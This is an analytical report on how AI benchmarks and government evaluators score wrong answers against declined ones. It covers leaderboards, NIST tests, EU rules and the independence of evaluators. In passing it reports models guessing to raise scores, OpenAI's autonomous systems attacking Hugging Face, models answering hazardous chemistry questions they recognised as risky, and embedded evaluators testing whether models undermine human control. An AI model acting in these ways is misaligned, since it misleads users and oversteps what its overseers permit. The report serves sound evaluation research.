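In October the company replaced the questions with a harder set of 3,000 and began calling the index the Net Score. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

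### How much honesty counts in the overall ranking

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, mostly of coding, office work and science. It uses two separate figures from AA-Omniscience, accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate), rather than the Net Score. In June 2026, accuracy had a weight of 8% and the non-hallucination rate 4%. Artificial Analysis raised these weights to 10% and 5% in September and kept them in version 5, released on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

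This combination has a strange effect, which GPT-5.5's April results can illustrate if the current weights apply to them:

| Results per 100 questions | Points for accuracy (up to 10) | Points for non-hallucination (up to 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 correct, 37 wrong, 6 declined | 5.70 | 0.70 | 6.40 |
| One more correct, one fewer declined | 5.80 | 0.60 | 6.40 |
| One more wrong, one fewer declined | 5.70 | 0.58 | 6.28 |
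| All declined | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Answering a question it had declined would not raise GPT-5.5's score, even if the model were certain to be right. Its accuracy would rise, but its 37 errors would become a larger share of the questions it had failed to answer correctly. For a weaker model with 30 correct answers, 21 wrong and 49 declined, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds about 48%. The confidence threshold for answering therefore varies from model to model, probably by accident. Using the Net Score itself would fix it at 50% for every model.

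The 5% weight can still affect which model ranks first. If GPT-5.5 had cut its hallucination rate to Claude Opus 4.7's 36% without losing accuracy, it would have gained 2.5 points at the current weights. When version 5 appeared, the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55. But GPT-5.5 led the April index by three points despite its 86% hallucination rate, and a developer can gain as many points by improving its model's coding or office work.

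Most of the other tests in the index score a declined task as zero, the same as a failed one. The earlier SimpleQA results suggested that tests that penalise wrong answers would need to make up 23% to 53% of the index before abstaining would raise a model's overall score. AA-Omniscience makes up 15%. The comparison is rough because results on factual questions may not apply to coding tasks.

Artificial Analysis has gone further in tests outside its main index. In its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This penalizes fabrication in long documents, which open rubrics have no ready way to do. But a model that declined the task would also get no credit, so attempting it can't lower the model's score.

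### Humanity's Last Exam and stated confidence

Humanity's Last Exam gives no points for declining. Its standard prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and its owners publish a calibration error next to accuracy. That figure doesn't measure how often a model states falsehoods, as two invented models show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 10 | 90 |
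| Wrong answers | 90 | 10 |
| Confidence stated every time | 10% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 40 points |

Model B makes one-ninth as many errors but has the larger calibration error because its stated confidence is lower than its accuracy. Calibration is still useful to people who see the stated confidence, since they could at least tell from Model A's not to rely on its answers. It is much less useful to people who see only the answer.

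The grading instructions also penalize some honest replies, because the grader records 100% confidence when a reply gives no figure. A model that says only "I don't know" is therefore counted as wrong and completely certain. To protect its calibration score, it would have to state a confidence of 0%.

In version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of its questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. The company still uses the official prompt, so models state their confidence, but according to its methodology it reports only the share of correct answers, overall and for each half. The exam's owners can't make a leaderboard publish every result their prompt collects.

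HLE-Diamond also has 272 questions with images. Models that can't process images receive only the text, and the company grades them on all 1,000 questions. For many of the 272, the honest reply is presumably that the model can't see the picture, but that earns no points, while a lucky guess would earn one.

Artificial Analysis's Decision Index, which tests models on choosing between options, includes the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues want owners to do with existing benchmarks, except that it isn't in the company's main ranking.

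### Whether developers responded

Developers pay attention to Artificial Analysis. In a June talk, Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), an Artificial Analysis founder said that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all cited the company when announcing recent models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* cited the Intelligence Index and listed AA-Omniscience as one of its ten components, but the index is a weighted average, so a reader can't see an 86% hallucination rate in it. Anthropic has gone further by reporting net scores, correct answers minus wrong ones, in the system cards it publishes with new models.

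If the new score had changed how developers train their models, hallucination rates should have fallen after November 2025. They fell at some companies and rose at others:

| Developer | November 2025 | April 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 81% | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 92%; GPT-6 Astra: 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus: 48% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Fable 5: 55%; Claude Opus 5: 50% |
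| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 80% or more | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50% | – |
| xAI | Grok 4: 64% | Grok 4.20: 17% | – |

All these figures come from the original questions, although the company changed the grading model during that period. On October's harder questions, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had rates of only 4% and 11%.

Google's and xAI's results are what one would expect if the leaderboard had worked, but OpenAI's models guessed more for most of a year, even though its own researchers had published the case for penalties before AA-Omniscience existed. Then Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a drop in OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51% and a four-point rise in accuracy. OpenAI had therefore reduced guessing without losing correct answers, but the timing doesn't show why it did so. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction.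 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributed Opus 5's 50% rate to the model answering more often when unsure.

Companies also have reasons other than rankings to reduce hallucinations, such as customer complaints. Researchers could separate the causes by giving successive models factual questions that no leaderboard uses, without telling them that declining to answer is better than guessing. If a company had trained its models mainly for AA-Omniscience, they would improve much less on these questions than on the benchmark. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 40 between November and June, but most of that gain came from models answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Fable 5's record score to higher accuracy, not to fewer hallucinations.

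The company did invite developers to work on the problem. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) released 600 of the questions to help them build more reliable models. The company later removed those questions from the test and published new ones. When the new version came out, 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If a model later does much better on the public questions, its developer has probably trained it on them.

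### What a private owner controls

Artificial Analysis can revise its ranking far faster than a government can revise its standards. Its version history lists nine versions of the Intelligence Index between January and November 2026, whereas US health officials took 30 years to update their limits for laboratories. It has also been willing to drop tests that suited developers, as VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the January version removed three benchmarks that AI companies had long cited in their marketing.

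The same freedom lets the company affect who comes first. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, in which Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra. The company said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that models were now improving too fast for it to wait. Within days it replaced two more tests with ones on which GPT-6 Astra led, and by 9 September the two models were tied at 53. The company had planned the changes for version 5 and said that each one "stands on its own merits". Anthropic lost its sole lead without any change to its model, though nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis meant to help OpenAI.

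Revisions also prevent direct comparison with past scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63; a month later, the joint leaders scored 53 on harder tests. With version 5, the company introduced a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. The company also charts old and new AA-Omniscience scores side by side and explains that most fell because it had removed easy questions. This gives readers much of the benefit of a parallel run, since they can see that the models haven't become worse.

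A developer that disputes its score can check the published prompts and formulas, but not reference answers that are kept private. Private questions or answers accounted for 20% of the index in June and 60% in version 5. Keeping them private makes cheating harder, but it also makes developers more dependent on Artificial Analysis to find its own mistakes. The company decides whether to accept a complaint. It has corrected some mistakes, revising faulty AA-Omniscience questions and regrading every model on a physics test after the test's creators improved the grading.

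Artificial Analysis's judgement matters most where no scoring choice is obviously right. Claude Fable 5 passes some sensitive questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score, while another evaluator, Vals AI, published one score with them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is better because readers can see what a customer gets as well as what Fable 5 will do itself, without having to accept the evaluator's choice between them.

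Some of Artificial Analysis's funding comes from people in the AI industry. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. Developers also give the company early access to models and could stop doing so after a bad result. OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-5.5, and it still published the model's 86% hallucination rate.

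A charity such as Full Fact, the British fact-checking organisation, might have fewer commercial ties. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a planned public benchmark, with the first report scheduled for mid-October 2026. Full Fact asks leading models the same questions every day and assesses their answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a model communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations, so Full Fact could give credit for a hedged answer that would have to be marked right, wrong or not attempted on AA-Omniscience.

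Full Fact intends to publish all the results, which would let developers and the public challenge its judgements. But publication would also let developers prepare for questions that stay the same from day to day. If Full Fact wants a single ranking of which chatbots to trust, it will have to decide how heavily to penalise a false answer compared with an unhelpful one, as Artificial Analysis did.

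## Government AI institutes: NIST, the international network and the European Union

Artificial Analysis can change its scoring in days because it needs nobody's consent, but developers are free to ignore the result. Governments have more authority, and they don't sell models that compete in the rankings. The United States, an international network of government AI institutes and the European Union are working on how to evaluate AI. By late 2026 none of them had set a common penalty for wrong answers, although one American agency has chosen such penalties for its own tests since the 1990s.

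### NIST's contests for search and speech software

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that develops measurement methods and has no power to regulate AI companies. It began organising shared tests of search software in 1992. In 1996 it added speaker recognition, in which software judges whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. NIST gives every team the same data, announces the metric beforehand, scores the results and brings the teams together to compare methods. Teams get large, realistic data sets that few could afford to build alone.

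A speaker recognition system can miss the person it is looking for or raise a false alarm by matching somebody else. For about a decade, NIST weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With those weights, a system scores best by reporting a match whenever the estimated probability of a match is above 1/11, or about 9%. Competing teams accepted this ratio, which NIST had chosen and published.

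In 2008 NIST added a test in which software had to detect what people were doing in 100 hours of airport surveillance video. Nobody yet knew how an airport would weigh missed events against false alarms, so the organisers invented a typical use and set the penalties for each kind of error to suit it. Each system had to give a confidence score as well as a yes-or-no decision. NIST could then plot how many events the system would miss at each rate of false alarms, and a user with different priorities could read the result from the curve. Ravikumar's proposal to publish AI scores at a range of penalties would give users a similar choice.

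### New tests on data that developers never see

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 2026) describes a new programme that follows the same pattern. Outside organisations supply a data set and a task, and developers submit models. NIST keeps the data private so that nobody can train on it, much as clinical laboratories receive blind samples. The programme started with three tests and results for one model, which NIST identifies only as "Example Model 1".

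NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tests, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the model's scores. Lower scores are better on all three. The last column, calculated from NIST's formulas, shows what a program could score without looking at the images.

| Test | What the model must do | Trials | Example model's score | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny devices that trap electrons | Give the probability that a measurement shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 | 0.22 or lower, by giving each a probability of one third |
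| Human genome | Decide whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50, by always giving the same answer |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 | 1.00, by always answering "no" |

On the first two tests, the example model did worse than a program that ignored the images, and NIST's margins of error are too small for chance to explain the difference. A reader who saw only "0.27" could not know this. The public safety score avoids the problem because NIST scales it so that the best result possible without looking at the images equals 1.

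The quantum-dot test rewards a model for admitting uncertainty, though it doesn't offer "I don't know" as an answer. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026) defines the score as the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, averaged over the three possibilities. This is Brier's score for weather forecasts divided by three. When the correct label is certain, the possible results include:

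- All the probability on the correct state: 0
- One third on each state: 0.22
- All the probability on a wrong state: 0.67

A model that is certain gains 0.22 if it is right and loses 0.44 if it is wrong, compared with spreading its probability evenly. Certainty therefore raises its expected score only when it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, the same threshold that an error penalty of 2 sets. The model can do better still by reporting its actual probability estimates. NIST has therefore already used a proper scoring rule in a government test of AI models, on a task where the test can ask for probabilities directly.

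NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) weights both kinds of error equally by averaging their rates. This score doesn't account for a third kind of answer, such as "unsure", so a model that is unsure has to guess.

### A false alarm that costs twenty times as much as a miss

The public safety test also requires a yes or no answer, but it penalizes false alarms far more than misses. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) sets the penalty for a miss at 1 and for a false alarm at 20, and assumes that only 1% of cases show a real emergency. Suppose a model takes this 1% rate into account and estimates the probability of an emergency as p. Answering "yes" has an expected penalty of 20(1 − p), and answering "no" has an expected penalty of p. "Yes" is the better answer only when p exceeds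 20/21, or about 95%.

NIST combines the two error rates as follows:

score = share of emergencies missed + 1,980 × share of false alarms among the other cases.

The formula multiplies the false alarm rate by 1,980, which is the cost ratio of 20 times the 99 ordinary cases for each emergency. One false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST followed this formula, its example model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies. A model that found every emergency but raised a false alarm in more than one in 1,980 ordinary cases would still score worse than one that always answered "no".

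NIST doesn't explain why these costs make a miss one-twentieth as costly as a false alarm, and the ratio is hard to defend without an explanation. NIST says that a false alarm makes a dispatcher review images for nothing, while a miss means that nobody alerts the dispatcher. Most people would presumably consider the miss worse. If the two costs were reversed, a model should answer "yes" whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 5% instead of 95%. Emergency services can at least see the ratio and object to it, because NIST published the formula.

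The specification mentions a fixed prompt but doesn't indicate that the prompt states the costs. Developers can read the costs and tune a model for them, but an untuned general-purpose model would have no information about how cautious to be, which is the problem open rubrics address.

### What NIST can ask of developers

Entering NIST's tests is voluntary, but NIST publishes the results of every submitted system and names the organisation behind it. This rule is stricter than AILuminate's, which let developers opt out, but it may discourage companies that expect to do badly. NIST offers entrants some protection in return. According to its *FAQs*, it handles submitted models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material.

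NIST also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to other data. It hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests, including language tests, and to publish a leaderboard. The road map gives no dates for this growth because it depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

A test of short factual questions with stated penalties would fit easily into this programme. NIST would own the scoring rule, hold the answers and have no model of its own in the ranking. But NIST lets each test have its own metric, so even a successful test wouldn't change how other benchmark owners score theirs.

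ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method, the TEVV-Athlon, that gives organisations still more freedom by helping them design evaluations for their own needs instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital could use it to choose a much higher error penalty than an advertising agency. This is sensible for buyers who can run their own tests, but most chatbot users depend on scores published by others.

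### CAISSI and the testing of dangerous knowledge

A separate centre at NIST works with AI companies. It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the Trump administration's term for AI. The centre's draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NIST describes it as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices for developers and evaluators.

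In a list of open research questions, NIST complains that some published benchmark results omit error bars, which show how much a score might vary by chance. Error bars describe the evaluator's uncertainty about the score, so a leaderboard could add them to every result and still give a model no credit for expressing its own uncertainty.

CAISSI also helped Scale AI develop DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions about knowledge that could help someone make useful or dangerous substances (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and Scale keeps them private.

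Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use, but usually answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

The accuracy figures that FedScoop reports don't separate wrong answers from declined ones. A model that scored 67% might have answered the other third of the questions wrongly, refused them for safety reasons or admitted that it didn't know. Users would want to tell these apart. So would a security agency, because a model that refuses to answer may still have dangerous knowledge.

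This helps explain why government institutes have given so little attention to abstention. Officials who want to know whether a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon need it to attempt every question, including those on which it has only a 30% chance of being right. An open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers would suit them well, since telling a model to guess can reveal knowledge that abstention would hide, as it did with GPT-5-mini. The same questions could also be used to measure reliability if the penalty were raised.

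CAISI's most recent draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, the difference that access to AI makes to what a person can do. NIST opened the draft for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. In an uplift study, researchers typically give randomly chosen participants access to an AI model and compare their performance with that of people who work without it.

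Researchers could use such trials to choose the error penalty. Suppose a trial gives one group a correct answer from a model, a second group a wrong answer, and a third "I don't know". If a correct answer saves people 10 minutes compared with "I don't know", and a wrong one delays them by 30, the penalty for that task should be 3 points when a correct answer earns 1. The figures would vary by task, but benchmark owners would have evidence for their choice.

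### The framework that the White House did not publish

The US government has also prepared tests that outsiders can't inspect. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using them.

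The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, by the AI commentator Marcus (2026), reports that the group had obtained 132 pages by mid-September and describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

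There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. A published hacking task could end up in a model's training data and stop measuring anything, and a detailed list of what the government tests could show attackers what it overlooks. These are reasons to hide the tasks, but they apply much less to the scoring rule. NIST's new programme publishes its formulas, sample sizes and margins of error while keeping its data private. MLCommons does much the same with AILuminate.

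A secret metric can help officials decide what to do about one model, but it can't become a common standard. Other evaluators can't apply it, and a developer can't tell whether its rival faced the same test. If NIST had left the 20-to-1 ratio in its public safety test unpublished, nobody outside the agency could have questioned it.

### The international network's guidance

Governments started an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China,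 whose companies also build leading models, is not a member.

Members of the international network first tried running tests together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Britain, Japan and Singapore to develop shared ways of testing AI agents. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

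In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance document, which AISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, announced at a meeting in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests on language models. It asks them to:

- decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and check that the benchmark measures it;
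- grade every model's answers with the same criteria and the same grader;
- check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample;
- adjust prompts and settings on one part of the questions and report results from another;
- keep complete records of prompts, answers, grades, settings and software versions;
- publish margins of error, and read through answers to look for mistakes and cheating.

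The document states only what evaluators "should" do. It sets up no reporting or inspection, and member governments don't promise to follow it themselves. By comparison, the WMO's manual specifies which scores each weather centre "shall" provide and assigns an expert group to monitor compliance.

The guidance sets no penalty for wrong answers and no credit for abstention. It defines a refusal as a response to a model's safeguards and suggests that evaluators may need to change their prompts to reduce refusals. It mentions calibration only as something to check in the grader. It advises evaluators to choose a metric that suits their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance or worst-case figures for risk. Its example is a company that uses AI to screen job applicants, which might care more about missing good candidates or more about letting weak ones through. An evaluator could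 use the same reasoning to justify penalizing wrong answers, but another could choose plain accuracy and follow the guidance equally well.

Two of the document's exclusions make a scoring rule harder to include. It covers neither the design of new benchmarks nor propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model's willingness to guess is arguably a propensity. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the document also excludes the interpretation of results.

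### Where the guidance would help, and where it could cause trouble

The advice on keeping records may be the most useful for changing scores, because an evaluator who has kept every answer can re-score them all later with any penalty. The guidance also recommends numbering versions so that a major change in design gets a new first digit. A switch from accuracy to penalised scores should count as a major change.

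The guidance also recommends grading every model identically, but it allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. This allowance needs care with open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the prompt. An evaluator who adjusts the rule's wording for each model may change how often that model abstains, as Moon's tests showed. Benchmark owners should therefore keep the wording of the rule the same for every model, even if they let evaluators adjust the rest of the prompt.

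Dividing the questions also makes the reported result less precise. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of them for adjusting prompts and 20–30% for the reported result, though it stresses that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. If an evaluator reported results on a fifth of SimpleQA, or 865 questions, a model with 50% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points either way, compared with 1.5 points on all 4,326 questions. Evaluators who compare closely ranked models would do better to adjust their prompts on a different set of questions.

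Member institutes could influence scoring more directly through software. The guidance recommends two packages for running evaluations, Inspect from AISI and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both include many public benchmarks. Their maintainers could add a standard "I don't know" option and have the packages report correct, wrong and declined answers by default. Errors would then be visible unless evaluators took steps to hide them, whereas many evaluators now have to do extra work to show them. This wouldn't require an international agreement, although leaderboards could still display only accuracy.

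The network took about seven months to turn its San Diego discussions into a finished document. American work shaped much of the document. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and the final guidance explicitly builds on NIST AI 800-2. NIST added that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. A recommendation on error penalties could also start as an American draft and become a shared text, but other members might want evidence that the chosen penalty didn't favour American companies.

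After the network's San Diego meeting, AISI reported agreement that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but no agreement on how. The distinction matters for guessing because a chatbot with a search engine can look up an answer that the model alone would have to guess or decline to give.

### What European law requires

The European Union is the only one of the three that can fine a developer for failing to evaluate a model. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The duty applies to any company, wherever it is based, that offers such a model in the EU. The Act scheduled the European Commission's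 power to enforce these rules to start in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't define the protocols. Developers can show that they comply by using a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025. According to the network's guidance, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that a test must correctly measure what happened in it, its results must apply outside the test, and somebody else must be able to repeat it.

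Two developers could meet all these requirements and still report figures that nobody can compare. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* how much results depend on the scoring. In five benchmarks that test whether a model gives harmful answers, they separated the prompts from the scorer, which is the combination of AI grader, instructions and scale used to judge whether an answer is unsafe. They ran 13 open models on all five sets of prompts and applied every scorer to every response.

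The results for one set of prompts, from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, were:

| Scorer | Share of responses it rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | About 45% |
| HarmEval | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | About 12% |

The responses were the same in every row. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's checked for specific harmful details. All five benchmarks took their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so a common definition of harm was not enough to make their scores comparable.

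For 8 of the 13 models in the experiment, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the pattern suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample was small. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks, but those in the middle moved more, and one model adapted for finance shifted by nine ranks. A regulator might therefore be able to identify the very worst models without a common scorer, but would need one to compare similar models.

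The European rules for systemic risk also have a different purpose from a leaderboard, because they address dangers such as AI help with weapons and cyberattacks. Developers send their main safety documents to the Commission's AI Office. Even if the EU required a penalty for wrong answers in systemic-risk evaluations, companies could still advertise their accuracy on public benchmarks.

Article 15 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants, is more directly relevant to the problem of guessing. Makers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. The article also requires the Commission to work with measurement authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks. It doesn't specify a metric, but a supporting standard could require makers to report wrong and declined answers separately.

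### How long a formal standard takes

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to have the most important standards ready by late 2026. Following such a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted it and published a reference to it, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This gives companies strong reasons to adopt the standard and to argue over the numbers in it.

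The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write international standards, which ISO says usually take about three years from proposal to publication. A specification they published in 2022 describes how to measure how well software sorts items into categories, using metrics such as precision and recall, and lets users decide which ones matter to them. ISO/IEC 42119-8, the benchmark standard that MLCommons is helping to write, could do the same for penalised scores. NIST wants to speed up this kind of work. NIST (2025) describes a pilot project in which it prepares "zero drafts", early texts that are as complete as possible, for standards bodies to develop further. One of them covers AI testing.

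| Route | Could it specify an error penalty? | Who would have to use it | Time taken so far, or usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new NIST test | Yes, for that test | Developers who enter | About three months from collecting data to launch |
| International network's guidance | It could recommend one | Nobody | About seven months from discussion to document |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for evaluations of systemic risk | Companies that sign | About ten months to draft the first version |
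| European standard | Yes | Nobody directly, but it eases legal compliance | More than two years, with the first deadline missed |
| ISO/IEC standard | Yes | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | About three years |

Benchmarks change much faster than the last two routes allow. Artificial Analysis went through nine versions of its main index in less than 11 months. A standard that named particular benchmarks, or set a penalty to suit the error rates of current models, would probably be out of date when it appeared.

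The arithmetic of penalties doesn't go out of date in this way. A formal standard could define an abstention, set the wording that tells a model how errors will count, and require evaluators to report correct, wrong and declined answers along with scores at several stated penalties. Benchmark owners could then replace their questions as often as they liked. NIST could try the wording in one of its own tests while the standards bodies were still drafting.

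## Independence, competition law and enforcement among AI evaluators

Even with a formal standard for reporting errors, an organization would have to choose a penalty, apply it to rival companies' models and get those companies to accept the results. People would trust the scores only if that organization were independent of the developers. It would also need some leverage over any developer that preferred its old score. If developers agreed on the rules among themselves, they would have to comply with competition law.

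### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have recently started to give outsiders access to their internal work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

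In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, had started work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their scope varies, as their announcements and the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show:

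| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | How much it can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Four agreed areas, with six staff for four months |
| METR | Behaviour that developers did not intend, in one large training run | Its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Selected tests for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
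| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

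These evaluators study dangerous behaviour, not whether a model guesses at factual questions. But their contracts show what developers will currently agree to give an outside evaluator, and where a scoring body should ask for more.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and has said pooled or government money would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including their funding.

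METR shows that an evaluator can operate without developers' money. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses them from employees of leading AI companies, and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. However, it accepts free use of the companies' models, which would be expensive to replace. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

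More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the heads of Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. The letter asks that evaluators:

- have no owner or governing body drawn from the leading AI companies, and no other significant business with them;
- accept no payment that depends on their findings;
- keep editorial control of their reports;
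- have funding that would continue after an unflattering result.

The letter recommends AEF-1, a standard the forum wrote. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is assessing and offers him a job there at four times his salary. The evaluator also worries that a critical report would end his invitations to evaluate. AEF-1 can require people to disclose many conflicts, but it cannot remove an evaluator's hope of future access.

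These pressures can be large. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but few evaluators are likely to ignore the possibility of such an offer. OpenAI's protocol addresses part of the problem by including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

A body that scores models for guessing can avoid much of this dependence by testing released models as an ordinary customer. Kalai and colleagues' experiment showed that such tests are cheap, so a scoring body with modest funding from several sources could pay for its own and refuse free or early access to models. Without early access, it would publish its results a little later.

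### What a company can keep out of a report

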